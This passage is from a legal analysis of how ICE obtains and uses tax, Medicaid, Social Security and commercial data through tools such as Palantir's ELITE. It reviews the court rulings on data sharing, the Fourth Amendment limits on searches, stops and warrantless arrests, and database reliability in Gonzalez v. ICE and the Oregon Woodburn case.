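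Much of the coverage cites one of two very different figures for the IRS's mistakes. The government says the IRS wrongly processed fewer than 5 percent of the 47,289 records, according to Thomson Reuters' *Gov Urges 1st Circuit to Lift Block on IRS-ICE Data Sharing*, which would be fewer than 2,365 people. The government says the IRS misapplied a lawful policy and that the mistakes are now being corrected.

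Kollar-Kotelly counted about 42,695 violations, or 90 percent of the records, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules IRS violated federal law* (2026). She included every case where the IRS had matched a person by taxpayer number without confirming that ICE had supplied the person's address. The government's figure appears to include only cases where the address was visibly missing or incomplete.

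The judge's figure is the better measure of whether the IRS followed the law, because the law requires the IRS to check each request before answering it. The figure does not show that ICE sent false addresses for 42,695 people, since the IRS never checked the addresses and many may have been real.

Kollar-Kotelly made this finding in February 2026. She could not grant further relief while the government's appeal was pending, so she issued an "indicative" ruling to tell the parties and the appeals court how she saw the new evidence. According to Law&Crime, she wrote that the IRS had "likely" committed several violations.

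The penalties for unlawfully disclosing tax records are much heavier than those under the Privacy Act. Willful disclosure is a felony. A taxpayer can also sue for $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure, even a careless one, without proving financial loss. At that rate, 42,695 violations would cost about $42.7 million. The government would have a defence if its employees had misread the law in good faith, but that defence will be harder to make for future disclosures. The appeals court wrote that the IRS was "now on notice twice over", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026).

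### The order that binds ICE

ICE was not a party to the case, according to Judge Kollar-Kotelly's opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Her injunction stops the IRS from sending more records in the same way but does not stop ICE from using the 47,289 records it already has.

In the Massachusetts case, four community organisations asked Judge Talwani to bar ICE and DHS from viewing, copying or relying on the IRS data, including to find, arrest or deport anyone. She granted the request, finding that the IRS had dropped a long-standing policy without a reasoned explanation, although noncitizens had relied on it when they filed returns. According to FedScoop's *Judge blocks IRS-ICE data sharing agreement*, she noted that their filings bring in tens of billions of dollars in tax revenue.

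Talwani also found that ICE's handling of the addresses violated section 6103, which permits their use for criminal investigations but not for civil enforcement. According to Thomson Reuters, she concluded that ICE was not "organizationally capable" of keeping data for the two purposes apart.

Part of her reasoning is vulnerable on appeal. She ruled 19 days before the D.C. Circuit, in *Centro*, treated the agreement as unreviewable and saw no point in sending it back for a better explanation. The First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, does not have to follow *Centro* but may find it persuasive. Her finding about ICE's handling of the data is less vulnerable because it would hold even if the IRS may lawfully answer address-only requests.

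At the hearing, the First Circuit's judges repeatedly suggested that the government's theory would let it seek nearly anyone's tax records, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. The court could still lift the injunction. ICE could then try to use the 47,289 addresses again, though section 6103 would still limit their use to criminal investigations.

### Have tax records reached ICE's Palantir tools?

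There is no public evidence that IRS addresses have entered ELITE, ICM or ImmigrationOS. The ELITE user guide does not list the IRS as an address source. The rulings describe the IRS sending addresses to ICE but do not show those addresses reaching these systems.

ICE would struggle to put tax addresses on ELITE's map lawfully, even if the IRS's disclosure had been lawful. Agencies that receive tax information must store it securely, record any further disclosure, restrict access to people entitled to see it, and return or secure it when finished. Officers throughout ICE's deportation branch carry ELITE on their phones and use it for civil arrests. An HSI investigator could perhaps keep a tax address in a restricted ICM file for a single criminal case, which would be much closer to what Congress allowed.

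Palantir also works for the IRS, so some people assume that it has joined IRS data with ICE's. IRS criminal investigators have used Palantir's software for years to trace links among suspects and transactions. In April 2025 Wired reported that Palantir was also helping with a project to make the IRS's databases searchable through a single interface.

None of this shows that tax records are moving to ICE. Two agencies can buy software from one company without either seeing the other's files, and Palantir says it keeps each government customer's copy of the software separate. Sharing a supplier might make it easier to connect the agencies' systems later, but an IRS employee who used that connection to send ICE a taxpayer's address would still need an exception in section 6103.

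### Social Security records

The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, has addresses for a large share of the population. Different laws protect different parts of its files. Employers' reports of a worker's earnings are tax information, so section 6103 still protects them at the SSA. The Privacy Act and the Social Security Act protect other records, such as benefit applications.

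Judge Chhabria let ICE have Medicaid addresses because other federal laws on disclosure, in that case 8 U.S.C. 1360(b), take precedence over the Social Security Act. His reasoning would apply equally to addresses on Social Security benefit records, but no court appears to have decided whether ICE may have them on that basis.

Another part of section 1360 already requires the SSA to share some records with the immigration authorities. When an employer reports earnings under a Social Security number that the SSA gave to a noncitizen without permission to work, the agency must hand over that person's name and address. The requirement dates from 1996 and covers a narrow group, since most people in the country illegally never received a number of their own.

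The plaintiffs in *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent* contended that the SSA, like the IRS, had agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with ICE and had carried out the agreement. In January 2026, the government defended both arrangements as legal, according to Law360's case page.

On January 27, Talwani denied the request for an order against the SSA without prejudice, which means that the plaintiffs can try again with better evidence. She wrote that the record held too little evidence to find that tax information had passed from the SSA to ICE, or was likely to. Her reasoning covered only tax information, so it leaves open whether the SSA shared addresses from its other files. No public evidence shows that ICE's Palantir tools contain SSA addresses, and the ELITE guide does not list the SSA as a source.

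### The SAVE citizenship checks

SAVE, the DHS system for checking citizenship, has used Social Security records since May 2025. Judge Sooknanan ruled against that expansion in *League of Women Voters v. DHS*, but the Supreme Court has let DHS keep using the expanded system for now.

Her ruling found a violation of the same Social Security Act, but it need not conflict with Chhabria's because the two cases concerned different people. Section 1360(b) applies to information about noncitizens, while a state that checks its voter roll through SAVE mostly submits the names of citizens.

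SAVE should matter less to deportation officers than its size suggests, because the 1986 immigration law bars the use of SAVE information for non-criminal immigration enforcement. The Supreme Court's order did not change that. However, the ban leaves an important gap for criminal cases. It is a crime for a noncitizen to vote in a federal election or falsely claim to be a citizen, so a SAVE result could lead to a criminal investigation by HSI. A conviction could then become a ground for deportation.

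A SAVE result also gives a person's status but doesn't show where to find them. Its most natural use in a tool like ELITE would be to remove citizens from the map, and a correct result would do that well. But Social Security files can be out of date for people who became citizens after they got their numbers, so a system that relied on those files could leave a naturalized citizen on the map.

No public evidence shows that ICE's Palantir tools contain SAVE results or the Social Security data behind them. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which runs SAVE, is one of ELITE's named address sources, but those addresses more likely come from applications for green cards and other benefits than from SAVE.

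### Why ICE did better with Medicaid records

ICE won the right to use some Medicaid addresses for ordinary deportation work, but its effort to use tax addresses has mostly failed, mainly because the privacy laws treat exceptions differently. The Medicaid rule allows disclosure under any other federal law that provides for it, so a broadly worded immigration statute was enough. Section 6103 of the tax code allows only the exceptions in that code, and the one available to ICE covers criminal investigations.

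The type of legal defect also affected what the agencies could fix. In the Medicaid case, Chhabria allowed part of the sharing once the agencies had explained their change of policy. A better memo could likewise resolve Talwani's objection that the IRS had not explained its change, but it could not resolve the D.C. Circuit's finding that the IRS's procedure likely violated the statute. To fix that, the IRS would have to check each request properly, which may be impractical for a list of 1.28 million people.

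The orders also protect different groups. Chhabria's order covers people in 22 states but excludes those he considers unlawfully present. Kollar-Kotelly's injunction against the IRS is not limited to particular states. Section 6103 protects every taxpayer, including a person with a final removal order who files taxes using an IRS-issued number.

The tax rulings could still help ICE. If it sent the IRS 200 separate requests, each naming an investigator and giving the known address of someone it was actually investigating for refusing to leave the country, the D.C. Circuit's decisions would support disclosure. ICE could use the addresses it received to build criminal cases, but it could not add them to the map its officers use for civil arrests.

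## When can a database lead justify a search, a stop or an arrest?

A lead in ELITE can show officers whom to look for and where, but it seldom justifies a stop or an arrest by itself. An officer needs specific facts about a person to stop them, and probable cause to believe they are removable to arrest them. An arrest without a warrant also requires reason to think the person will get away before the officer can get one. Courts have generally not treated looking someone up in government files as a search, although a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 strengthened the case against buying phone-location data without a warrant.

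Most limits on searches, stops and arrests come from the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures. Courts apply it to people inside the country whatever their immigration status, so it protects many people the Privacy Act does not cover.

### Is it a search to combine records or buy them?

If looking at records counts as a search, officers usually need a warrant from a judge. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court has tested for a search by asking whether officials intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. It later held that people lose that expectation in information they hand to someone else, a rule known as the third-party doctrine. Police could therefore get a customer's cheques from a bank (*United States v. Miller*, 1976) and a list of dialled numbers from a phone company (*Smith v. Maryland*, 1979) without a warrant.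 The doctrine clearly covers an address that someone gives to a landlord or a utility company.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for phone-location records. Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained at least seven days of a suspect's movements from his wireless carriers. The Court held that this was a search because the records revealed far more about a person's life than a cheque does, and because nobody really chooses to share them, as a phone creates them automatically. The Court called its decision narrow and left *Miller* and *Smith* in place.

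Eight years later, the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended the exception. After a credit union in Virginia was robbed, police obtained a warrant requiring Google to disclose which phones had been within 150 metres of it. Google first gave them data on 19 phones without names, then more data on nine, and finally the names of three users, including the man later charged. The government argued that obtaining only two hours of location data was not a search, and that users had chosen to turn the tracking on. The Court rejected both arguments but left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

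The vote was 6–3. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have asked instead whether the location record was one of Chatrie's own "papers" or "effects". In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito stressed that the data covered a short time around a public place. The ruling may not help Chatrie, since courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that courts will admit the evidence in his case.

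An officer who draws a shape on ELITE's map does something similar to the police in *Chatrie*, since both search a database for people connected with an area. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in the opinion that taking only a small amount of data is little protection when officials can select it from "an all-encompassing database". But her concern was that the government could reconstruct everywhere a person had been. ELITE's known sources give a person's recorded address, which is much closer to the bank and phone records in the older cases.

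### The argument from aggregation

Critics can argue that combined records reveal more than each record does alone. When an address from a health department and an arrest record from a police department are joined with a photograph, an immigration history and a map, an officer can find a stranger in minutes. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*, when it held that a person has a privacy interest in a compiled criminal record even if each entry is public somewhere, because few people would ever gather the entries by hand. In *Carpenter*, the Court similarly relied on how hard it had once been to follow someone for days.

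The government replies that an agency does not search anyone by consulting records it lawfully holds. Officers have long run licence plates through police databases without a warrant, and courts have generally accepted the practice. *Reporters Committee* interpreted the Freedom of Information Act, not the Constitution, and concerned giving a file to the press. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concerned how police obtained records from a company, and neither decided whether officials need a warrant to analyse records they already have.

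The government has the better argument under current law, at least for addresses and immigration files. But its main premise is that it lawfully holds the records, and ICE does not lawfully hold a Medicaid or tax address that it received in breach of a statute or an injunction. The breach would remove that premise, though it would not automatically make the lookup a Fourth Amendment search.

### Can ICE buy what it would need a warrant to demand?

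Data brokers sell location records that they collect from phone apps and online advertising. In 2024 DHS announced that it was ending its contracts for bulk phone-location data. ICE has since started buying such data again, according to *DHS is Circumventing Constitution by Buying Data*, an ACLU article by Venkatesh and Yu (2026). The article describes a tool that lets officers monitor a neighbourhood for phones and follow the devices to their owners' homes or workplaces.

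Chad Mizelle, then the top lawyer at DHS, concluded that ICE could use purchased phone location data without a warrant, according to an internal memo obtained by BuzzFeed News. A heavily redacted two-page ICE memo that the ACLU later obtained appears to distinguish *Carpenter* because the purchased data is tied to a phone's advertising ID, not to a name or number. Venkatesh and Yu answer that a phone's movements between home and work soon identify its owner. *Chatrie* weakens ICE's distinction further. Google had withheld names until the last step in that case, but the Court did not conclude from this that no search had occurred.

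A stronger argument for the government is that a sale is voluntary. *End-Running Warrants*, a student article in the Yale Law & Policy Review, accepts that people reasonably expect privacy in the records brokers sell. It still concludes that the Fourth Amendment does not apply, because an agency that buys data on the open market is not exercising government power in the constitutional sense. Tokson's *Government Purchases of Private Data* (2024) questions the widespread assumption that the amendment can never apply to a purchase. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Resch's *Surveillance for Sale*, compares the practice to police paying a landlord for a spare key instead of asking a judge for a warrant.

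Both sides can find support in the wording of *Chatrie*. The opinion refers to police who "demand the information", which suggests compulsion, but also to police who "gained access" to it, which would cover a purchase. The Court did not discuss brokers, and Resch found no court that had squarely decided whether buying location data is a search. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a warrant, passed the House in 2024 but did not become law.

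The dispute matters less for ELITE than for ICE's phone-tracking tools. ELITE's likely commercial source, CLEAR, supplies addresses, and buying someone's last known address is probably not a search even if buying a month of their movements is. The dispute would matter more for ELITE if ICE added phone-location data to its map, but no public document shows that it has.

### What does a stop require?

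An officer may walk up to anyone and ask questions, as long as the person is free to leave. Holding someone even briefly requires reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that suggest this particular person is breaking the law. In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), Border Patrol agents stopped a car because its three occupants looked Mexican. The Supreme Court held the stop unlawful because apparent ancestry could be one relevant factor but could not justify a stop by itself.

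Being in a suspicious place is not enough either. In *Brown v. Texas* (1979), the Court rejected the stop of a man in an alley in an area known for drug dealing, because nothing distinguished him from anyone else there. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), it allowed a stop in a similar area because the man had also run away when he saw the police. The same reasoning applies to a cluster of pins on ELITE's map. The cluster describes the block, and some residents have no pin. Even if the map were right that a third of the adults there were removable, an officer could not tell from the cluster alone whether a particular person was one of them.

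A lead about a named person would ordinarily justify a stop if, for example, an officer has a file containing the person's photograph and final order of removal, and sees a man who matches it leaving the listed address, because those facts concern him alone.

The closest Supreme Court precedent on database leads is *Kansas v. Glover* (2020). A deputy ran a truck's licence plate, learned that the registered owner's driving licence had been revoked, and stopped the truck without seeing who was driving. The Court held 8–1 that he could reasonably assume the driver was the owner. It added that other facts could defeat the assumption, such as the owner being in his sixties and the driver looking to be in his twenties.

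*Glover* helps ICE justify stopping a car when a plate check shows that the owner has a final removal order. It helps much less if the check shows only an "immigration nexus", since that phrase can cover naturalized citizens. The owner in *Glover* could not legally drive because his licence had been revoked, but a past visa application does not make it illegal for someone to be in the country.

### The Los Angeles stops

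The main test of these rules is *Vasquez Perdomo*, a lawsuit over the immigration raids that began in Los Angeles in June 2025. Workers and membership organisations alleged that masked agents were stopping people because they looked Latino. On July 11, 2025, Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong issued a temporary order barring agents in the Los Angeles area from basing a stop solely on any combination of apparent race or ethnicity, speaking Spanish or accented English, being at a place such as a bus stop or car wash, and type of work.

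The Supreme Court paused that order on September 8, 2025, over the dissent of three justices. The majority gave no reasons, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing only for himself, explained his vote. He doubted that the plaintiffs could seek an order about future stops, since they could not show that agents were likely to stop them again. He also thought the stops were probably lawful. About 10 percent of people in the region were there illegally, he wrote, and many of them gathered at certain places to look for work, took jobs that required no paperwork, and spoke little English. In his view, ethnicity alone could not justify a stop, but it could count alongside such facts.

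Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the dissenters that these facts describe a very large number of citizens and lawful residents. Kavanaugh's figure of 10 percent illustrates her point, because it means that nine people in ten are there lawfully. The other factors might raise the odds that a person is there unlawfully, but nobody had measured by how much.

Kavanaugh's reasoning is also the best available defence of using a heat map to plan stops. If the share of unlawful residents across a region of 20 million people can count towards suspicion, the government could argue that a map of a single street should count for more. But he combined the regional figure with facts about the people stopped, such as their work and language, so even on his view a cluster of pins on a map would not be enough by itself. His opinion also does not bind other courts.

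After the case returned to her with much more evidence, Judge Frimpong of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California granted a preliminary injunction in October 2026 (*Vasquez Perdomo v. Mullin*, 2026). She found that the plaintiffs would probably prove that the government has a policy in the Los Angeles area of stopping people because they look Latino, or Latino and working class. She restated the rule that suspicion must be "particular to that person", and held that such a policy would also violate the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal treatment.

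Some of the testimony shows how agents inferred people's immigration status from where they were. One agent described an area as full of people without status who were looking for work, and identified them as older Hispanic men "just hanging around". Another chose a location because a colleague's friend had told him that people without status were likely to be there. An exhibit summarized the Border Patrol's approach as "See bodies, chase bodies."

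The 2026 injunction may be consistent with the Supreme Court's pause of the 2025 order because the two orders address different grounds for stops. The 2025 order barred agents from relying on a combination of four factors, which Kavanaugh thought could sometimes be enough to justify a stop. The 2026 order is aimed at stops based on looking Latino or looking Latino and working class, and Kavanaugh accepted that ethnicity alone cannot justify a stop. The part covering ethnicity combined with apparent class is more open to challenge, because he considered the type of work relevant. The judge noted that her 2026 order does not finally decide whether the policy exists. None of her findings depend on ELITE, and much of the evidence concerns Border Patrol agents, not ICE officers.

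### What does an arrest require?

Congress expects immigration officers to get a warrant before most arrests. Under 8 U.S.C. 1226(a), the government may arrest a noncitizen on an administrative warrant and hold the person while an immigration judge decides the case. A different warrant form covers people who already have a final removal order. Officers can get either one far more quickly than a judicial warrant.

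The exception is 8 U.S.C. 1357(a)(2). For someone already inside the country, an officer may make an arrest without a warrant only after finding reason to believe two things:

- the person is in the United States in violation of immigration law;
- the person is "likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained".

Courts read "reason to believe" in the warrantless arrest statute as probable cause. An ELITE address score is no evidence that a person is in the country unlawfully. A high score may also count against finding that the person is likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained, because someone with a known, current address is easier to find again.

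The escape exception should rarely matter for people on a target list, because officers who compile a list in advance have time to prepare warrants for everyone on it. It matters most for people whom officers did not plan to arrest, such as a target's roommate or the passengers in his car. A lead about the target contains no information about their immigration status.

### The January 2026 memo on escape

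In January 2026 Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, sent officers a five-page memo on the second finding, the likelihood of escape. Officers had usually judged this by flight risk, looking at the person's home, job and family. Lyons told them to consider instead whether the person would still be at the scene, or at another clearly identifiable place, once they had a warrant.

The statute's wording gives him some support. It refers to escape "before a warrant can be obtained", which may be a matter of hours, whereas flight-risk factors come from decisions about whether someone will turn up to court months later. But almost everyone leaves the place where an officer happens to meet them. If walking away counts as escape, officers could arrest nearly anyone they suspected of being in the country illegally without a warrant, and the warrant requirement would rarely apply. Judges in Colorado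 and Washington, D.C., had already ordered officers in late 2025 to assess the risk of escape person by person.

In September 2026 the court in *Vasquez Perdomo* barred agents in its district from using the memo's approach. ACLU SoCal's *Federal Court Blocks Unlawful Warrantless Immigration Arrests in Southern California* (2026), a statement from one of the groups representing the plaintiffs, describes the memo as suggesting that being undocumented was enough. The court found that agents were "regularly abstaining" from any analysis of escape, and that this was a policy, not the work of a few agents. In a sample of 113 arrest records, nearly 80 percent contained no assessment of escape risk or relied largely on boilerplate.

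The injunction requires agents to consider everything they know about a person before a warrantless arrest and to write down their analysis of escape risk. The court also certified a class covering people arrested since June 6, 2025 without a warrant or an individual assessment. The documentation requirement could matter for database leads, because an officer who had the person's address on his phone would have to account for it in his written explanation. A court in Oregon has considered the same statute in a case about arrests made with ELITE.

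### What happens at the door

ELITE mainly supplies home addresses, and the Fourth Amendment protects homes most strongly. In *Payton v. New York* (1980), the Supreme Court held that police generally may not enter a home to make a routine arrest without a warrant. With an arrest warrant from a judge, they may enter the suspect's home if they have reason to believe he is inside. In *Steagald v. United States* (1981), the Court held that police looking for a suspect in somebody else's home need a search warrant for that home.

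No judge signs an administrative warrant, so it has usually been understood not to let officers enter a home without consent. In a May 2025 ICE memo, which became public through a whistleblower in January 2026, Lyons wrote that officers could use force to enter the home of a person with a final removal order on an administrative warrant alone. DHS argues that such a person has already had a full hearing and lost. But that hearing decided whether the person may stay in the country, and no neutral official has considered whether officers have good grounds to enter a particular house. A federal judge in Minnesota ruled in January 2026 that officers had violated the Fourth Amendment by forcing their way into a man's home on such a warrant.

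Even on ICE's theory, officers must have the right house. If the target moved out last year, the people now living there are in the position of the homeowner in *Steagald*, and the warrant does not authorize officers to enter. An address that scores 77 could well be someone else's home by the time officers arrive.

In *Kidd v. Mayorkas* (2024), a federal judge in Los Angeles held that ICE officers need a judge's warrant to enter the private area around a home when their purpose is to make an arrest. Anyone may knock on a door to talk, but in the judge's view that permission does not extend to officers who come to arrest the occupant. The ruling helps explain why officers may prefer to wait in the street for people to come out.

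An arrest may be lawful even if officers take the wrong person, provided they had good grounds to arrest the person they were looking for and their mistake was reasonable. In *Hill v. California* (1971), police went to a suspect's apartment and found a man who fitted his description. The man truthfully told them he was someone else, but they arrested him anyway, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrest. Someone arrested because of a wrong database match may therefore have no Fourth Amendment claim against the officers, which makes the reliability of the system that sent them more important.

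### Gonzalez v. ICE: arrests requested from a database

Courts considered that question at length in a case about an older system. When local police arrest someone, ICE can send the jail a detainer, asking it to hold the person for up to 48 more hours, excluding weekends and holidays, so that ICE can take custody. Detainers lead to an estimated 60 to 70 percent of ICE arrests, according to *Update in the Gonzalez v. ICE Litigation Against ICE Detainers* (2022) by ILRC, an immigrant-rights legal centre.

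Los Angeles police arrested Gerardo Gonzalez, a US citizen born in California, on state charges in December 2012. An ICE agent ran his name through several databases. One listed his birthplace as Mexico, and the agent found no record of a lawful entry and concluded that Gonzalez was removable (*Gerardo Gonzalez v. ICE*, Ninth Circuit, 2020). A person born in California has no entry record, but the wrong birthplace made the missing record look like evidence that he was removable.

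The detainer kept him from posting $95,000 bail, because the jail would have continued to hold him for ICE. He sued in June 2013, and ICE cancelled the detainer within hours. A second plaintiff, Simon Chinivizyan, was a US citizen born in Uzbekistan whom the jail was holding only because of a detainer.

By the time of the trial in 2019, ICE had automated much of the process:

1. Police take fingerprints at booking, and the prints go automatically to the FBI and to IDENT, a DHS database with more than 237 million identities.
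2. If the prints match, software searches about ten databases for other records of the person, including visas, border crossings and immigration court cases.
3. A contractor at an ICE centre in Laguna Niguel, California, reviews the result and recommends whether to issue a detainer.
4. An ICE officer decides.

Staff at the centre did not investigate beyond the databases. The centre issued nearly 50,000 detainers in the 2019 fiscal year and covered about 42 states outside office hours. IDENT matched fingerprints very accurately, so the records usually belonged to the right person. The dispute was over whether they showed that person's current legal status.

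The evidence suggested that database checks often wrongly identified people as removable. From May 2015 to February 2016, ICE issued 12,797 detainers based on database checks. It later lifted 771 of them, about 6 percent, because the person was a citizen (42 cases) or otherwise not removable. At that rate, about 3,000 of the detainers the centre issued in 2019 would have been mistaken.

The true error rate is probably higher than six percent, because that figure counts only the errors that ICE discovered. Trial evidence indicated that ICE never took custody of up to 80 percent of the people named in the centre's detainers. Many of them were in places where local law limits cooperation with ICE, so their detainers were not necessarily wrong, but ICE had less opportunity to find out whether they were right.

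Judge André Birotte ruled for the plaintiffs in September 2019. He found that the databases often contained incomplete data and significant errors, or were "not designed" to show whether someone was removable, according to Cardozo AELJ's *Ninth Circuit Reversed and Remanded District Court's Ruling* (2020). In his final judgment (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2020), he held that the databases lacked "sufficient indicia of reliability" for probable cause. He barred ICE from issuing detainers from his district based only on database searches.

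### Why the appeals court reversed, and how the case ended

In September 2020 the Ninth Circuit threw out that injunction and told Birotte to reconsider. It found three errors:

- **His findings were incomplete.** ICE relied on sixteen databases, but he had found only six unreliable, according to Courthouse News.
- **He gave too much weight to purpose.** A database can supply good evidence of removability even if the agency built it for something else.
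- **He did not look for systemic error.** He needed to ask how often ICE's searches of the whole set of databases led to wrong conclusions.

ILRC's *Explaining the Gonzalez v. ICE Litigation Against ICE Detainers* (2021) pointed out that this was not a finding that the databases were reliable. The plaintiffs also won an important part of the appeal. The court held that when a jail keeps holding someone on an ICE detainer, the Fourth Amendment requires a neutral decision-maker to review probable cause promptly, as it does after a criminal arrest. The trial court had thought that rule did not apply to civil immigration cases.

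Birotte never had to make the new findings, because in February 2022 ICE agreed that its Los Angeles office and the Laguna Niguel centre would not issue detainers based solely on database checks. A separate settlement on the other claim provided for neutral review of detainers. No court finally decided whether ICE's databases could support an arrest.

The plaintiffs in *Gonzalez* did not challenge detainers against people with final removal orders or pending removal cases, so the case did not cover those people. A recorded final order is usually good evidence that someone is removable, unless a court has blocked the removal. If ICE used ELITE only for people with final orders, as one part of Palantir's description suggests, *Gonzalez* would offer them little help.

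### The test for a system like ELITE

The appeals court's three criticisms imply that a court judging a system of records should examine every source the system uses, disregard each source's original purpose, and measure how often the combined result is wrong. The third step has roots in *Herring v. United States* (2009), in which police arrested a man on a warrant that a clerk had forgotten to remove from a database. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the evidence because the mistake was isolated, but suggested that routine or widespread errors could change the result.

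No court has set an acceptable error rate. Probable cause requires only a fair probability, so a system that was wrong 6 percent of the time would probably be accurate enough for most individual arrests. In its brief in *Gonzalez*, EFF (2020) argued for a stricter approach. It wrote that courts expect testing, certification or audits before they trust breathalysers, drug-sniffing dogs and software, and that ICE's databases had not been independently tested. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a case about a drug dog, the Supreme Court declined to require a fixed checklist, though it treated certification and controlled testing as good evidence of reliability. Under *Harris*, ICE would not need any particular certificate, but it would need some evidence that its system works.

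ELITE would be harder to defend than the detainer system in two respects. The detainer system began with fingerprints from a person already in custody, while ELITE begins with records that may belong to two people with the same name. A citizen named in a mistaken detainer also had some time to object before ICE took custody, but an officer with a bad lead may make the arrest himself.

ICE has a good defense if its officers confirm removability before acting, as the user guide requires. The arrest would then rest on that check, and the plaintiffs in *Gonzalez* objected only to detainers based on databases alone. The defense is weaker if the officer confirms removability by opening the same records on another screen, because the arrest still depends on the databases and ICE would have to show how often they are wrong.

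## What did the Oregon court find about arrests made with ELITE?

In February 2026 a federal judge in Oregon found that ICE had probably been breaking the law there by arresting people without a warrant and without considering whether each one was likely to escape. Officers testified that ELITE's map covers a very broad group of people and that its leads are generally not accurate. The judge did not decide whether ICE may use ELITE or the records behind it. In November he found that ICE had "consistently failed to follow" his order and that an officer had lied in an arrest report.

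The case is *M-J-M-A- v. Wamsley*, before Judge Mustafa Kasubhai. The first plaintiff is a woman who sued under her initials. Some documents call the case *M-J-M-A- v. Hermosillo*, and the appeal is called *Cruz Gamez v. Lyons*, after a second plaintiff and ICE's then acting director.

### The arrests in Woodburn

Woodburn is a mostly Latino city south of Portland where many farmworkers live. On October 30, 2025, ICE arrested more than 30 of them, as Bartholomew (2025) reported in *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful*. It was one of the largest immigration raids in Oregon in recent memory.

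Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* recounts the events in the judge's opinion. The operation began with "intelligence" from ICE's Portland field office, which sent a team to an apartment complex. One officer called the place "target rich" in the team's group chat. According to the testimony, he meant that several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal or immigration nexus, the officers' phrase for past contact with the immigration system. Agents then read out licence plates at random to another officer, who ran them through a database.

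The officers saw a man get into a white van, checked its plate and concluded the registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming who was driving. The team later said it had suspected smuggling or trafficking, but Kasubhai called those claims unfounded and pretextual.

The plate check gave the officers some basis for stopping the van, since under *Kansas v. Glover* a match to an owner with a final removal order might have justified the stop. It was not evidence about anyone else inside.

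M-J-M-A- was in a van on her way to work, apparently the same one, when officers smashed its window and pulled her out, according to IBTimes UK. An officer photographed her and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app that ICE uses to compare a face with photographs on file. The app returned a "similar person", but the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned a different person.

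At least one of those two results was wrong, possibly both. Kasubhai wrote that an image search could not establish who a person was, and that only fingerprints would make officers certain. The two results gave the officers poor evidence of M-J-M-A-'s identity, and therefore of her immigration status. Kasubhai did not rule on whether ICE may scan people's faces in the street.

ICE took her to a detention centre in Tacoma, Washington, the same day. Her lawyers immediately filed a habeas petition, which asks a court to decide whether a detention is lawful. ICE had released her by November 3, but Kasubhai kept the case going and ordered the officers involved to testify in person. He overruled the government's objection to the hearing, and nine government witnesses testified on December 2 and 3, according to Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

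By mid-December, five of the other people arrested in the operation were free, and their detentions had been ruled unlawful. Lawyers had been able to reach only five of the more than 30 people arrested, so the other arrests may have gone unexamined.

### What officers said about ELITE

J.B., who works in one of ICE's fugitive operations units, described ELITE in the most detail of any officer. He called it "basically a map of the United States" and "kind of like Google Maps", according to a transcript that 404 Media bought. He also said officers use it to see how densely people of interest live in an area. This may have been the first time ICE disclosed in court that it uses ELITE.

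According to the opinion, ELITE plots people with an immigration nexus. That could mean little more than some earlier dealing with the immigration authorities, and could include people who immigrated lawfully and later became citizens. But Palantir's description of the tool covers only foreign nationals.

The testimony makes it considerably more likely that naturalized citizens appear on the map, but it does not prove that they do, because the officers were explaining what a phrase could cover. None of the published accounts describes a pin for a particular citizen, and ICE's filters might remove citizens before an officer sees them.

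The judge also highlighted testimony that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". J.B. said that the app could show 100 percent and still be wrong, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Agents Admit Using Creepy Spy Tech in Deportation Frenzy*. The 100 percent seems to be the address confidence score. "Not accurate" could refer to addresses, identities or immigration status, and an officer might fairly call a lead inaccurate only because the person had moved.

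This is an officer's impression, and the appeals court in *Gonzalez v. ICE* wanted a measured error rate before anyone judged a set of databases. But it is evidence from someone who uses the tool, and ICE has published no figures that contradict it. Kasubhai treated it as a warning that inaccurate data could lead agents to people who were in the country lawfully.

The hearing did not establish ELITE's exact part in the choice of the apartment complex. ELITE may well have helped, since J.B. said officers use it to find denser areas. But the opinion attributes the choice to "intelligence" from the Portland office, and the accounts of it do not explain what that intelligence was. The "target rich" message was about vehicles, which officers check by licence plate. IBTimes UK reported that ELITE had flagged the neighbourhood, which goes further than the evidence.

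The judge found that officers had picked Woodburn and similar towns because large numbers of farmworkers lived there. ICE would probably not have needed Palantir's software to know that.

The officers were also under pressure to make arrests. One testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, and Stephen Miller, a senior adviser to the president, had publicly named a national target of 3,000 a day. Such orders give a team a reason to go where many possible targets live and to arrest other people it meets there.

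### The legal ground for the injunction

In January 2026 M-J-M-A-'s lawyers turned her case into a proposed class action. Victor Cruz Gamez, a 56-year-old grandfather who had lived in the United States for more than 20 years, joined as the second plaintiff. ICE had arrested him on his way home from work on October 14, two weeks before the Woodburn raid.

The plaintiffs relied on the Fourth Amendment, the statute that limits arrests without a warrant, and the APA. Kasubhai granted a preliminary injunction after a hearing on February 4 and explained it in an opinion on February 27.

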